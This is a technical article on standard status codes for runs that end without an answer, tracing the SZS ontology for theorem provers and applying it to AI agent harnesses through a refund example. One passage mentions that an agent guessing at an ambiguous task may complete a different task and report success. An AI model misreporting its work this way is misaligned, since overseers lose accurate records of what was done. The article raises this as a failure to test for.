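# Standard status codes for unfinished and failed runs, from theorem provers to AI agents

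## What it can mean when a run stops without an answer

A status code is a short value from a fixed list that records how a run of a program ended or what the run established. Developers of automated theorem provers have shared such codes since the early 2000s. Their list, the SZS ontology, is named after Sutcliffe, Zimmer and Schulz, and one branch of it describes runs that have produced no answer. Builders of AI agents now have a similar need, because when an agent stops partway through a task, a person or another program has to use the record it leaves to decide what to do next.

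### Provers, solvers and agents

An automated theorem prover takes a set of assumptions (the axioms) and a statement (the conjecture), and searches for a proof that the conjecture follows from the axioms. In an example from the University of Miami's *What is Automated Theorem Proving?*, the axioms are "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man", and the conjecture is "Socrates is mortal". The prover uses only the form of the sentences, so it needs no information about men or mortality. According to Sutcliffe (2008), in *The SZS Ontologies for Automated Reasoning Software*, provers mostly run inside larger systems, such as a NASA system that generates certifiable programs, and the host system usually treats the prover as a black box. The result therefore often goes to other software before a person sees it.

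Solvers try to determine whether any choice of values makes every constraint in a list true. SAT solvers handle constraints on true-or-false variables, and SMT solvers also handle others, such as arithmetic constraints. The SMT solver cvc5 returns "sat" (such a choice exists), "unsat" (none does) or "unknown". Model finders search for a concrete structure in which the axioms hold. If the conjecture is false in that structure, the structure is a countermodel and the conjecture does not follow from the axioms.

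The simplest definition of an AI agent in Wolfe's *Agent Evaluation* is a large language model that autonomously uses tools in a loop. The model reads the task, calls a tool such as a database query or a payment system, reads the result and picks the next step. The loop continues until the model stops or something else stops it, usually the harness. The harness is the software that runs an agent or a prover, limits its time, steps or spending, and records how the run ended. The overseer is the person or program that reads that record and decides what happens next.

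### One question, five endings

*MACE 2.0 Reference Manual and Guide* (McCune, 2001) walks through a small session with a prover, Otter, and a model finder, MACE. The question is whether all groups are commutative, meaning that x\*y always equals y\*x. A group is a set with an operation \* that obeys three rules: some element e leaves everything unchanged (e\*x = x), every x has an inverse g(x) with g(x)\*x = e, and brackets do not matter, so (x\*y)\*z = x\*(y\*z). The integers under addition are a group.

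The user writes down the three rules and adds the opposite of the conjecture, a\*b != b\*a, for two unspecified elements a and b, then gives the same file to both programs. If Otter derives a contradiction from it, all groups are commutative. If MACE finds a structure that satisfies every line, that structure is a group that is not commutative.

If the user forgets the full stop after one of the axioms, neither program begins its search. MACE has an exit code for input errors, 19, and its output file should point to the mistake, so the user can fix it and run the file again. The manual of Prover9 (2009), Otter's successor, lists the same code for a user's syntax error and a bug in Prover9, so the user has to read the output to find out whether the fault is in the input or in Prover9.

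With a correct file, McCune's user asks MACE for a countermodel with exactly four elements. Otter finds no proof, and MACE finds no model and exits with code 12, named UNSATISFIABLE_EXIT. The manual warns that this code does not mean the input is unsatisfiable. It means that MACE completed its search within the given size and constraints without finding a model. The original question is still open. More time would not help, because the four-element search is finished. The user has to change the method or its scope, in this case by trying larger sizes.

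At size six, MACE succeeds after 1.13 seconds. With a one-second limit, the run would probably have stopped just before reaching the answer, with code 13 for the time limit. That result would give no information about groups. It would be reasonable to allow more time, though the code doesn't guarantee that more time will be enough.

The six-element result is a multiplication table for elements numbered 0 to 5, in which 1\*2 is 3 and 2\*1 is 4, so not all groups are commutative. This answer is as final as a proof would have been, so the next step is to correct the question rather than run it again. McCune wonders what happens with the extra rule x\*x = e. In the table e is 0 and 3\*3 is 4, so the new rule excludes this countermodel.

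For the amended question, an Otter output hosted by Harvey Mudd College proves commutativity from the extra rule, with a proof length of 5 by Otter's count. The argument is short enough to do by hand. Since every element times itself gives e, (x\*y)\*(x\*y) = e. Multiplying both sides by x on the left and y on the right gives (x\*x)\*(y\*x)\*(y\*y) = x\*y. The left side simplifies to y\*x, so y\*x = x\*y.

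The user can now accept the result, after some checking. TPTP's *The ATP Process*, a guide from the project that maintains the standard library of test problems for provers, has the user verify the proof and establish that the axioms are consistent, because anything follows from contradictory axioms. A small typing mistake in the group file could make the input contradictory. In Otter's notation, names that begin with u through z are variables, and a and b are constants. A user who typed x\*y != y\*x instead of a\*b != b\*a would be asserting that no element commutes with any element, including itself. Since every element commutes with itself, Otter would almost immediately find a "proof" that all groups are commutative, without using any of the group axioms.

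### What the word "failed" throws away

Suppose a harness logs the proof as "succeeded" and the other four endings as "failed", and a calling program retries every failure with twice the time. The retry makes sense for the run that hit its time limit, but the malformed file will stop at the same error and the four-element search will again find nothing. Logging the countermodel as a failure does the most harm, because it puts a correct and final answer under the same heading as a missing full stop, and someone may go on trying to prove a false statement.

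People try to prove false statements often enough that tool builders have designed against it. Murray, Andronick and Klein (2013), in *Advanced Topics in Software Verification*, tell students that most lemma statements are wrong the first time. They quote a user who was stuck on a goal that seemed certain to be a theorem. After five or ten minutes, the user tried Nitpick, a countermodel finder, which produced a counterexample within seconds. The Nitpick manual, part of the documentation for the proof assistant Isabelle, says, "Proving non-theorems is hard work." This evidence comes from the tool's admirers and its own manual, and it includes no measurement of the hours lost. Still, it is clear how people lose time this way, because without a countermodel a false conjecture looks the same to them as a hard theorem.

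Loosely worded messages cause trouble too. According to DHBW Stuttgart's *E REMARKS.english*, notes on the prover E, the message "No proof found!" meant that a model exists, which is an answer. When E gave up, it printed "Failure: Out of unprocessed clauses!" A script searching for "no proof" would have recorded an answer as a failure. Sutcliffe notes that some provers also mislead by printing "unsatisfiable" for a problem with axioms and a conjecture when they have shown that the conjecture is a theorem.

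### Soundness, completeness and certificates

How far a user can rely on any of these endings depends on whether the tool is sound and whether it is complete. A tool is sound if whatever it claims to have established is true. A prover is complete if it can find a proof of every conjecture that follows from the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) ranks soundness first, because an unsound prover can draw false conclusions from true information without the user knowing, while an incomplete one leaves some true statements unproved.

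Incompleteness here means that the method cannot settle every question of the kind asked, so a run may stop without an answer before its budget runs out. cvc5's *SMT Solver Outputs* lists incompleteness and an exceeded resource limit as possible reasons for "unknown". These call for different responses, and a user can query the solver for more detail about which one applied.

When a tool supplies a certificate, which is data that another program or person can check, users don't have to trust that the tool is sound. The six-element table is a certificate. A checker can confirm it without knowing how MACE found it, by testing the identity and inverse rules for each element, testing the bracket rule for all 216 triples, and comparing 1\*2 with 2\*1. For an "unsat" result, the certificate is a proof that derives a contradiction from the constraints step by step, and cvc5 can print one. A run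 that stops at its time limit supplies no such evidence about the question itself, so others can check only how long it ran.

### Why better provers will not remove the problem

No prover for first-order logic, the language of "for all" and "there exists" that the group axioms use, can always end with a proof or a countermodel.

A conjecture follows from a finite list of axioms exactly when the statement "if the axioms hold, so does the conjecture" is valid, that is, true in every structure. Kurt Gödel proved in 1930 that a statement of first-order logic has a proof if and only if it is valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) describes the search procedure that follows from this. The procedure generates all strings of symbols in order of length and mechanically checks whether each one is a proof. If the statement is valid, the search eventually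 finds a proof and can stop, but otherwise it may go on forever.

No procedure can list all the *invalid* statements of first-order logic. If one existed, we could run it alongside the procedure that lists the valid statements and wait for a given statement to appear on one of the lists. That would decide every first-order question, and a few years after Gödel's theorem Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no method can do so. Logicians call first-order logic semi-decidable because a search can eventually confirm any valid statement but may never stop on an invalid one.

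Running a model finder alongside the prover helps a good deal, and the Prover9 manual suggests doing this for the group question. The model finder catches false conjectures that have a small countermodel, but some false conjectures have only infinite ones. An example is an ordering in which nothing comes before itself, everything comes before something, and whatever comes before y also comes before everything after y. Only infinite structures satisfy these rules, so a finite model finder can try size after size and never finish.

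If a prover finds no proof in an hour, it might therefore find one a minute later, or there might be no proof at all, and the same is true of any time limit. But the problem is decidable for a fixed finite size. When MACE's four-element search found nothing, that was a firm result about four-element groups, though not about groups in general.

### No success is wider than failure

The five endings so far apply to finished runs, but a record may also describe a run that is still going. Sutcliffe therefore distinguishes "failure" from "no success", which everyday speech treats as the same. Failure means that the software finished its attempt and could not establish a result. "No success" includes failures, runs still in progress, and problems that no one has submitted yet. The current documentation, TPTP's *SZS Ontology*, keeps this distinction and has separate values for software that is still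 running, software that has not tried the problem, and software that has not tried it yet but might.

Counting problems that haven't been tried as failures makes a prover look worse than it is. Suppose an overseer checks a batch of 100 conjectures partway through and finds 40 proofs, 10 expired time limits and 50 problems still in the queue. If every problem without a proof counts as a failure, the prover has failed 60 times. But it has tried only 50 problems and failed on 10 of them, and the 50 in the queue aren't evidence of how well it performs.

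### The same endings for a refund

The five endings also apply fairly directly when a shop's AI agent handles a customer's refund request.

| Ending | What happened | What the overseer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Task done | The payment system holds a refund entry for the order | Accept, after looking at the entry |
| Shown impossible | The order is 90 days old and the shop's written policy stops at 30 | Tell the customer, or change the request, for instance to a repair |
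| Limit reached | The harness stopped the agent at its step limit | Check whether money has moved, then allow more steps |
| Stopped without settling it | The agent searched by name and by email, found no order and stopped with steps to spare | Try another route, such as a colleague with access to older records |
| Malformed request | The order number has too few digits | Ask the customer for the right one |

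Using a single "failed" status for the last four would do the same damage as in the group example. It would also lead to repeated actions, which rarely do harm with provers because repeating a proof search only takes more time. If an agent's refund went through just before the step limit, repeating it would pay the customer twice.

"Task done" also needs its own check. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript of an agent's run from its outcome, the final state of the environment. In its example, an agent ends by telling the user that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The refund entry here corresponds to that reservation, and is about as close to a certificate as this task allows.

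The two cases differ mainly in how precisely the task is defined. McCune's file specifies exactly what would count as a proof and what would count as a countermodel. It may fail to express what the user had in mind, as with the mistyped x\*y, but it still defines a definite question. "Refund this customer" usually comes without any such file, so it may be unclear whether the refund includes the delivery charge or whether store credit would do. If a manager can waive the 30-day rule, then the refund in the second row of the table was possible, but this agent wasn't allowed to issue it alone. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* suggests testing how a coding agent handles ambiguity by giving it an underspecified prompt and checking whether it asks a clarifying question or guesses. An agent that guesses may complete a different task from the one the user intended and report success.

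## How theorem provers agreed on a list of statuses

In the early 2000s, a program that called several theorem provers had to handle a different kind of answer from each. Some printed a full proof, while others reported only that a proof existed. *Communication Formalisms for Automated Theorem Proving Tools* (Sutcliffe, Zimmer and Schulz, 2003) called this second kind of answer the wonderful "yes" output.

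Some provers also reported "unsatisfiable" for a theorem because, as Otter did on the group question, they add the negation of the conjecture to the axioms and search for a contradiction. In the Socrates example, the prover would work with "all men are mortal", "Socrates is a man" and "Socrates is not mortal". No structure makes all three true, so that set is unsatisfiable. But the user submitted two axioms and a conjecture, and a calling program that reads "unsatisfiable" could treat the user's input as contradictory. Under the definitions Sutcliffe published in 2008, no problem can be both Theorem and Unsatisfiable.

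### Provers as services on a network

The first people to need a common vocabulary wanted to use provers over a network. Franke, Hess and colleagues described MathWeb in *Agent-Oriented Integration of Distributed Mathematical Services* (1999). MathWeb wrapped existing mathematical programs in software that let them use each other's services. The paper called the wrapped programs agents, though they were conventional programs that exchanged formal messages. The message language was based on KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. In *Communication Protocols for mathematical services based on KQML and OMRS* (2001), Kohlhase, Armando and Ranise worked on what such messages should mean and proposed a set of states for provers to report.

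By 2002 the system had become the MathWeb Software Bus, and several universities in Europe and the US used it every day. Zimmer and Kohlhase, in *System Description* (2002), complained that hardly anyone except their developers used provers, because it was hard to choose one, install it and learn its peculiar input format. The bus let a mathematician in Birmingham use a computer algebra system in Saarbrücken without installing it.

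One program on the bus, HR, invented mathematical concepts and produced up to 3,700 conjectures a minute, so many that no one could read all the provers' replies. HR could send a conjecture to several provers at once and request either the first result or, to compare the provers, all the results. The provers on the bus included E, Otter, SPASS and Vampire, and comparing them made sense only if they reported their results in the same terms.

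A client therefore asked for a state rather than for output. It sent a problem, a time limit (40 seconds in the published example) and the state it wanted, such as the one in which the prover has found a proof. The service replied with the state the prover had actually reached. Zimmer and Kohlhase extended the earlier set with states for errors, timeouts and searches that are "exhausted for some reason", and they made every first-order prover on the bus return one of the valid states. The "exhausted" state was ambiguous, because an exhausted search can disprove the conjecture or show nothing, depending on whether the prover discarded possibilities along the way.

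### The first list, in 2003

Jürgen Zimmer then wrote the 2003 workshop paper with Geoff Sutcliffe, who maintained the TPTP library of test problems, and Stephan Schulz, who developed E. They remarked that some larger standards projects had become stuck in "highly abstract and global ambitions". Their own, more modest proposal consisted of a common language for problems and proofs, and a hierarchy of result statuses based on the MathWeb work.

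Sutcliffe and colleagues defined sixteen statuses by comparing the models of the axioms (the structures in which all the axioms hold) with the models of the conjecture. If every model of the axioms is also a model of the conjecture, the status is Theorem. If the conjecture is false in some model of the axioms, as commutativity was in the six-element group, the status is Counter satisfiable. If the axioms have no models, anything follows from them, and the status is Vacuous theorem.

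The paper gave much less attention to runs that ended without an answer. Its diagram includes six labels for them: Error, Input error, Gave up, Timeout, Resource out and Unknown. The text doesn't define any of these, so developers had to guess, for example, whether Gave up was the right label for a prover that could not handle the type of problem.

### A branch for unsolved problems

Sutcliffe filled the gap about four years later with *The SZS Ontology*, a 2007 note requesting comments from developers. It divided all statuses into Solved and Unsolved and briefly defined 18 unsolved values.

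In the new branch, a prover has either not tried an unsolved problem or stopped while working on it. Stopped is divided by what ended the run. Error means the prover crashed, Forced means something outside the prover stopped it, and GaveUp means it stopped on its own. More specific values include User, a kind of Forced for when a user interrupts the prover, and Incomplete, a kind of GaveUp for when the prover's method cannot settle the question.

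Sutcliffe's diagram places some statuses under two headings. ResourceOut, which covers Timeout and MemoryOut, is under both Forced and GaveUp. This makes sense because a harness can kill a prover at the time limit, but a prover can also track the time and stop itself. Inappropriate, for a type of problem that the prover cannot attempt, is under both GaveUp and NotTested.

The most unusual addition was Assumed, which takes two other statuses as arguments. For example, Assumed(Timeout,Theorem) means that someone is treating the conjecture as a theorem although its real status is unknown, because the prover ran out of time. Work that depends on the conjecture can continue, and later readers of the record can see that the theorem status was a guess and why the real status is unknown.

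Sutcliffe could also promote the list through CASC, the annual competition for automated theorem provers, which he organized. (The name comes from CADE, the Conference on Automated Deduction.) Twenty provers and variants entered in 2007. In *The CADE-21 ATP System Competition (CASC-21)*, Sutcliffe (2007) wrote that their status messages "should" use the SZS ontology, meaning that this was encouraged but "not absolutely required". His note to developers pointed out the "cunning use" of "should", which left room for "stubborn people".

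### The 2008 tree and the status line

In the 2008 paper, Sutcliffe renamed the two halves Success and NoSuccess and raised the number of no-success values to 22. He added InProgress for software that is still running, and divided input errors into syntax, semantic and type errors. In 2007, ResourceOut had meant that the harness stopped the run. He redefined it to mean only that a resource ran out, so a developer no longer has to know which program enforced the limit.

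The paper also fixed how a prover should print its status. One of the examples is:

```
% SZS status GaveUp for SYN075+1 : Could not complete CNF conversion
```

The percent sign marks a comment in the TPTP language, so a program that reads the output as logical formulas will skip the line. To get only the status, a program can search for "SZS status" and take the next word, which is why every value is a single word. SYN075+1 is the name of the problem. Developers can write anything after the colon, so they can adopt the standard and keep their own messages.

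Sutcliffe asks for the status line as early as possible, and at least before any proof or model. Separate lines mark where the proof or model begins and ends, and name its form. Because the status comes first, it is on record even if the run breaks off while printing a long proof.

He did not expect provers to use the whole tree. For everyday purposes, the paper recommends two answers for a problem with a conjecture, Theorem and CounterSatisfiable, and two for a problem without one, Satisfiable and Unsatisfiable. For runs without an answer, it recommends four values: Timeout if the prover reached its processor time limit, GaveUp if it stopped because of incompleteness, Error if it stopped because of an error, and Unknown in any other case.

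The short list is easy to follow, but it loses some of the information that the tree was meant to record. Under the advice, a prover that runs out of memory reports Unknown, although the full list includes MemoryOut, from which the user would know what to change.

### Provers check the definitions

A reviewer's comments on the 2008 paper prompted Sutcliffe to test the ontology with theorem provers. He wrote the definitions of 19 success statuses as first-order axioms. The one for Theorem amounts to this, where Ax stands for the axioms of a problem, C for its conjecture and I for any structure:

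status(Ax, C, Theorem) holds if and only if, for every I, if I is a model of Ax then I is a model of C.

He then used provers to work out how each status relates to each of the others. The 19 statuses form 19 × 18 = 342 ordered pairs, and he looked for four relationships among them.

| Relationship | Meaning | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| isa | Every problem with the first status also has the second | 68 |
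| nevera | No problem has both | 179 |
| xora | Every problem has exactly one of the two | 4 |
| nota | A problem with the first status need not have the second | 89 |
| Not settled | The provers found no proof of any relationship | 2 |

Theorem and CounterSatisfiable are an xora pair, so every problem with a conjecture has exactly one of them as its true status, whether or not any prover can determine which. Theorem means that every model of the axioms is a model of the conjecture. If that is false, some model of the axioms makes the conjecture false, which is the definition of CounterSatisfiable. Timeout and GaveUp describe a run and don't change the status of the problem.

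Less obviously, a problem can be a Theorem without being Satisfiable. This happens when the axioms contradict each other, because every conjecture follows from contradictory axioms. Satisfiable requires at least one structure in which both the axioms and the conjecture hold, and contradictory axioms hold in no structure.

General-purpose provers such as SPASS and Vampire had little success proving the conjectures at first, because the definitions together made a large set of axioms. Sutcliffe switched to SRASS, a system that picks out the axioms relevant to each conjecture, and gave it 60 seconds per attempt. SRASS obtained either a proof from the prover EP or only an assurance from iProver that a proof existed, so the ontology's validation rests partly on results that came without a proof. Two pairs remained unsettled because they needed an example that the axioms did not supply, and Sutcliffe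 did not add one by hand because "that seemed like cheating".

As a result of the exercise, he added three statuses, corrected three definitions, removed four false isa links and added several links that nobody had noticed. That was a lot to fix in a list that specialists had been revising for five years. A program that relied on one of the false links could have drawn a wrong conclusion from a correct status.

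The exercise covered about half of the success statuses and none of the no-success values. Values such as "gave up of its own accord" describe events in a running program, which reasoning about models cannot test. A trial could test whether two developers would choose the same value for the same failed run, but the paper reports none.

### The list today

TPTP's current documentation lists 29 no-success values, made up of the 22 from 2008 and seven added since. The last column below shows whether each value first appeared in the 2003, 2007 or 2008 version.

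| Value | Meaning | First version |
|---|---|---|
| NoSuccess | No successful result, at least so far | 2007, as Unsolved |
| Open | Nobody has ever established an answer to the abstract problem | 2007 |
| Unknown | Nobody has ever established an answer to the problem as written for provers | 2003 |
| Assumed(U,S) | Someone assumes answer S, because the real one is unknown for reason U | 2007 |
| Stopped | The software tried and stopped without an answer | 2007 |
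| Error | An error stopped it | 2003 |
| OSError | An operating system error stopped it | 2007 |
| InputError | An error in the input stopped it | 2003 |
| SyntaxError | The input breaks the rules of the language | 2008 |
| SemanticError | The input has a semantic error | 2008 |
| TypeError | Typed input has a type error | 2008 |
| Unsemantic | A specification of semantics makes no sense | After 2008 |
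| UsageError | The error lies in how someone used the prover | After 2008 |
| Forced | An external force stopped it | 2007 |
| User | The user stopped it | 2007 |
| ResourceOut | Some resource ran out | 2003 |
| Timeout | A time limit ran out | 2003 |
| CPUTimeout | The limit on processor time ran out | After 2008 |
| WCTimeout | The limit on elapsed (wall-clock) time ran out | After 2008 |
| MemoryOut | The memory limit ran out | 2007 |
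| GaveUp | The software stopped of its own accord | 2003 |
| Incomplete | It gave up because it is incomplete | 2007 |
| Inappropriate | It gave up because it cannot process this type of data | 2007 |
| InProgress | It is still running | 2008 |
| NotTried | It has not tried the problem | 2007, as NotTested |
| NotTriedYet | It has not tried the problem yet but might | 2007, as NotTestedYet |
| Incorrect | It gave an incorrect answer | After 2008 |
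| NotVerified | Nobody has verified the solution | After 2008 |
| FailedVerified | The solution failed verification | After 2008 |

In 2008 Timeout meant that a prover had reached the limit on processor time. The two newer values separate processor time from elapsed time, which can affect what a user should do next. The 2007 competition limited processor time and set a second limit, twice as long, on elapsed time to catch provers that used so much memory that the computer kept moving data to and from the disk. A prover that reached the elapsed-time limit with processor time left probably needed more memory, and extra time would have helped it little.

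Competitions have since moved to limiting elapsed time. *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)* (Sutcliffe, 2026) sets a limit of at least 120 seconds of elapsed time per problem and no limit on processor time. The provers run on eight-core processors, so one that keeps all eight cores busy for 120 seconds uses 960 seconds of processor time. A run that hits the elapsed-time limit would not fit the 2008 definition of Timeout.

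With the addition of Incorrect and the two verification values, the list covers verdicts on a run as well as a prover's own report of how it ended. A prover that could tell its answer was incorrect would presumably not give it, so Incorrect has to come from someone else, such as a competition organizer or a checking program. TPTP has also added success values for the checkers. A checker that shows a proof to be faulty can report VerifiedBad, which counts as a success because the checker has done its job.

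TPTP has also changed its short list of recommended values. For problems with a conjecture, the list now includes ContradictoryAxioms alongside Theorem and CounterSatisfiable, so a prover can warn the user that a "theorem" follows only because the axioms are inconsistent. For runs without an answer, TPTP still recommends Timeout, GaveUp and Error, but it no longer recommends Unknown for all other cases.

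TPTP gives no reason for dropping Unknown from its recommended values, but the new definition may be part of the explanation. In 2008 Unknown meant only that the answer was unknown and that nobody had made an assumption about it, which is true after any unsuccessful run. It now means that nobody has ever established an answer for the problem as written, and one run of a prover can't show that. Developers no longer have a recommended value for a run that, for example, the user interrupted. They have to find one in the full list or use one of the three recommended values even though it doesn't quite fit.

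### From "should" to "must"

The competition rules became stricter in stages. The 2008 edition of TPTP's *The CADE ATP System Competition* still said that provers "should" use SZS values, but it required distinct messages for a proved theorem, a disproved conjecture, an unsatisfiable set of formulas and a satisfiable one. Developers could keep their own wording for a while, but they could no longer use "unsatisfiable" for two different results.

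By 2013 entrants were "expected to use" the ontology, according to that year's edition of TPTP's *The CADE ATP System Competition*. In the division where provers worked through large batches of problems, the rules already required the status line to follow the SZS standard and include the name of the problem file. The 2013 rules also ended the ranking in three divisions for "yes" answers given without a proof or model.

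From 2014 every entrant had to use SZS statuses, and the 2026 rules still require them. A prover now gets no credit for solving a problem unless it prints its status within the time limit.

In 2008 Sutcliffe named four provers that used the ontology and its output format: Darwin, E, Metis and Paradox. The 2026 rule applied to 23 systems, including long-established provers such as E, Vampire and iProver, and newer ones such as Drodi, written by an amateur programmer. This is good evidence that SZS is the standard among fully automatic provers for classical logic, but it doesn't show that other kinds of reasoning software use it. SMT solvers such as cvc5 normally give their own three answers instead.

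### Why developers went along

Most developers of automatic provers were already using the TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers) library when the statuses were introduced. Sutcliffe and Christian Suttner released its first version in 1993, after noticing that developers were testing their provers on small, hand-picked sets of problems and had abandoned some good ideas after testing them on unsuitable problems. The library uses SZS values for the status of its problems, and a companion library, TSTP, uses them for the solutions that provers have found. A developer can check a new prover's result on a TPTP problem by comparing the status it outputs with the one in the problem's file.

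Free software gave developers another reason to adopt the statuses. In 2003 Sutcliffe and colleagues promised a set of proof-processing tools that would work only with the new language and statuses. The language also allowed each step in a TPTP-format proof to carry a status showing how the new formula relates to the formulas it came from. A proof checker uses these statuses, so a developer who wanted to use the checker had to learn at least a few of them.

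The competition gave developers a yearly deadline and a public ranking. It also let Sutcliffe tighten the rule gradually, from "should" to a requirement over seven years. By then, compliance was probably not much of a burden for most entrants, since the standard usually requires only one extra line of output.

It's hard to say which of these mattered most, because the same people were behind all of them. Sutcliffe ran the library and the competition and wrote most of the standard, and Schulz's prover was among the first to follow it. The 2003 paper mentions a less successful standard, the DFG syntax. A German research programme had designed it in the 1990s as a common exchange format for logic problems, but the paper describes it as "not very widely used". Sutcliffe and colleagues also found its grammar awkward for both people and programs, though they do not say that this was why so few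 used it. They were proposing a rival format, so their account should be treated with some caution, but it suggests that a research programme's backing was not enough to get a standard widely adopted.

### How much of the list provers use

All this pressure, including the rule about four different messages, concerned only solved problems. Under the 2026 rules, the organizers record details such as whether the prover solved the problem, whether it printed a proof or model, and how long it took, but not why an attempt was unsuccessful. A prover that reports Incomplete scores the same as one that reports GaveUp, so developers have no competitive reason to report the reason precisely.

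This leaves many runs with little detail. By 2024 the TSTP library held more than a million runs, and about three in five had not solved the problem. TPTP acknowledges that the ontology has more values than provers commonly use, though it gives no figures for individual values. Since TPTP advises developers to report Timeout, GaveUp or Error, probably few report anything more specific.

In some runs the prover may not report a status. When time runs out, the competition software sends the prover a signal, which by default makes it exit. A developer can write code that catches the signal and prints a status first, but the rules don't require it. In the examples that accompany the 2013 rules, a run that reaches its limit has no SZS line and ends with "CPU time limit exceeded", a message from the program that enforces the limit. That program is a good source for the fact that a run timed out,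 and arguably a better one than the prover.

A harness cannot supply the reason for a GaveUp, because only the prover has that information. The short list uses GaveUp only for incompleteness, but in the documentation's example, the prover reports it because it could not finish translating the problem into clause normal form, a step that comes before the search for a proof. A user who relied on the short list would conclude that the prover's method could not settle the question, when the prover had not yet applied it. The difference appears only in the free text after the colon, so a program that reads just the status word will miss it.

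## Deciding which ending a run may claim

A prover that has derived everything it can without finding a contradiction can end with either GaveUp, which leaves the question open, or CounterSatisfiable, which settles it. Which one it may report depends on what it left out during the search.

### A search that runs out of work

Provers such as E and Vampire turn the axioms and the negated conjecture into clauses. A clause is a list of statements joined by "or", any of which may be negated. The prover keeps combining clauses to derive new ones. If it derives the empty clause, which contains no statements and so can't be true, the clauses contradict each other and the conjecture is a theorem.

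Suppose a user keeps the axioms "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" but asks the prover to show that Plato is mortal. Together with the negated conjecture, that makes three clauses:

1. x is not a man, or x is mortal
2. Socrates is a man
3. Plato is not mortal

According to Schulz and Sutcliffe's *Proof Generation for Saturating First-Order Theorem Provers*, mainstream provers of this kind all use some version of the same loop. The prover keeps a set of processed clauses, which is empty at first, and a set of unprocessed ones. It moves one clause at a time into the processed set and combines it with everything already there. Any new results join the unprocessed set.

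| Clause the prover moves | What it derives |
|---|---|
| 2. Socrates is a man | Nothing |
| 1. x is not a man, or x is mortal | 4. Socrates is mortal (from 1 and 2) |
| 3. Plato is not mortal | 5. Plato is not a man (from 1 and 3) |
| 4. Socrates is mortal | Nothing |
| 5. Plato is not a man | Nothing |

The unprocessed set is now empty, and combining any two of the five clauses gives nothing new. Logicians call such a set saturated. If the prover's rules are complete, they lead to the empty clause whenever the starting clauses contradict each other. They did not lead there, so some structure makes all the clauses true. In this case it is easy to find one: Socrates is a man and mortal, and Plato is neither. The axioms hold there and the conjecture is false, so the prover may report CounterSatisfiable. (Nobody told it that Plato was a man.)

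Suppose the user had included that axiom, as clause 6. It contradicts clause 5, so the conjecture is a theorem. But if the prover runs short of memory and deletes clause 6 before processing it, the search takes the same five steps and stops with the same five clauses. CounterSatisfiable would be false, and the prover may report only GaveUp.

The final clauses are identical in the two runs, so they can't show which status is right. The prover has to record that it deleted something. A single flag is enough if the prover sets it at the first such deletion and never clears it.

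### Which omissions matter

Provers routinely delete clauses, and most deletions are harmless. Once a prover has "Socrates is mortal", it can drop "Socrates is mortal or Plato is mortal", which adds nothing. The *E 2.4 User Manual* (Schulz, 2019) explains that E's standard rules stay complete because they remove only clauses that the remaining ones make superfluous.

Deleting more than that would save memory, because most of what a prover derives turns out to be useless. In *First-Order Theorem Proving and VAMPIRE*, Kovács and Voronkov show Vampire proving the theorem that Otter proved about groups in which x\*x = e. Vampire generated 203 formulas, and the proof contains 26 of them. On a hard problem, the useless formulas can fill the memory. Vampire then tries to discard some clauses and reuse the space instead of stopping at once.

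A prover can also leave out axioms before it starts. Some collections of general knowledge contain several million axioms, but a given question needs only a few of them. E has a filter that starts from the conjecture, selects axioms that share its rarer symbols, and then repeats this with the symbols in those axioms. Schulz warns that the automatic mode with this filter is "potentially incomplete", because the filter may leave out an axiom that the proof needs.

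The rules themselves may be too weak. Take these four clauses:

- p or q
- p or not q
- not p or q
- not p or not q

No choice of true and false for p and q satisfies all four clauses. The two that begin with "p" together give p, and the other two give "not p", which is a contradiction. But a prover that combines two clauses only when one of them is a single statement can't combine any of these, so it would stop immediately without finding the contradiction.

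Leaving out "p or q" also hides the contradiction, because the other three clauses are true when p and q are both false. A log from TPTP (2021) shows the prover Twee running with the options "drop-non-horn" and "give-up-on-saturation". A non-Horn clause contains two or more statements without a "not", such as "p or q". Judging by the names, Twee drops these clauses and gives up if it then runs out of work. It reported GaveUp after about half a second of a 120-second limit. Doubling the limit would not help, but a prover that can handle the missing clauses might.

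None of these omissions invalidates a proof. If some of the clauses contradict each other, the full set does too. A prover that has discarded half its axioms may therefore still report Theorem, but it may not report CounterSatisfiable just because it has no inferences left to make.

The order of the search can keep a prover from finding a proof. Schulz and Sutcliffe note that a complete search must not leave any clause unprocessed forever. A prover that breaks this rule may run forever on a theorem, but it can't wrongly conclude that it has finished, because the neglected clause is still in the unprocessed set.

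| Status | What has to be true of the run |
|---|---|
| Theorem | The prover derived a contradiction by sound steps, whatever it left out |
| CounterSatisfiable | The prover found a countermodel, or it ran out of work with complete rules and without leaving out anything that might matter |
| GaveUp | The prover ran out of work, but its rules were incomplete or it left out something that might matter |
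| Timeout or MemoryOut | A limit stopped the prover while it still had work to do |

### How E and Vampire keep the endings apart

By default, E stops by itself only when it has derived the empty clause or processed every clause. In the second case it prints "No proof found!", which means that no proof exists. But if a user gives E a memory limit in automatic mode, E periodically deletes clauses that it would probably never have processed. If E runs out of clauses to process after such deletions, it prints "Out of unprocessed clauses!" instead. A third message, "Clause set closed under restricted calculus!", is for users who have deliberately switched off some of the rules.

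This separation goes back to early versions of the prover. E's *TPTP_SUBMISSION* file, which describes version 0.32, has a result code "incomplete" for runs in which the prover discarded clauses for lack of memory and then had none left to process. Schulz wrote there that this had never happened in a test run, and the 2019 manual still calls it extremely rare.

In a more recent log from TPTP, it happens for what must be another reason. A version of E for higher-order logic, which is more expressive than first-order logic, printed "Out of unprocessed clauses!" within about 0.03 seconds of starting its search. It had read two axioms, filtered out none and processed 81 clauses, so memory can hardly have been the problem. Its rules for higher-order logic were probably incomplete. The message now seems to cover both runs that need more memory and runs that need a different prover.

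Vampire records the reason at the moment the search ends. In version 4.5.1, Vampire's *MainLoop.cpp* catches a time limit or a limit on search steps and stores it as the reason for termination, so the rest of the program doesn't have to work it out afterwards. "Satisfiable" and "refutation not found" are separate reasons. (A refutation is a derivation of the empty clause.)

Vampire's *UIHelper.cpp* turns the stored reason into output. If the search showed that the clauses are satisfiable, Vampire prints CounterSatisfiable when the problem has a conjecture and Satisfiable when it doesn't. If the search found a contradiction, Vampire checks whether the proof used the conjecture. If it didn't, the axioms contradict each other, and the status is ContradictoryAxioms. This check can miss contradictory axioms, because a proof may use the conjecture even when the axioms contradict each other.

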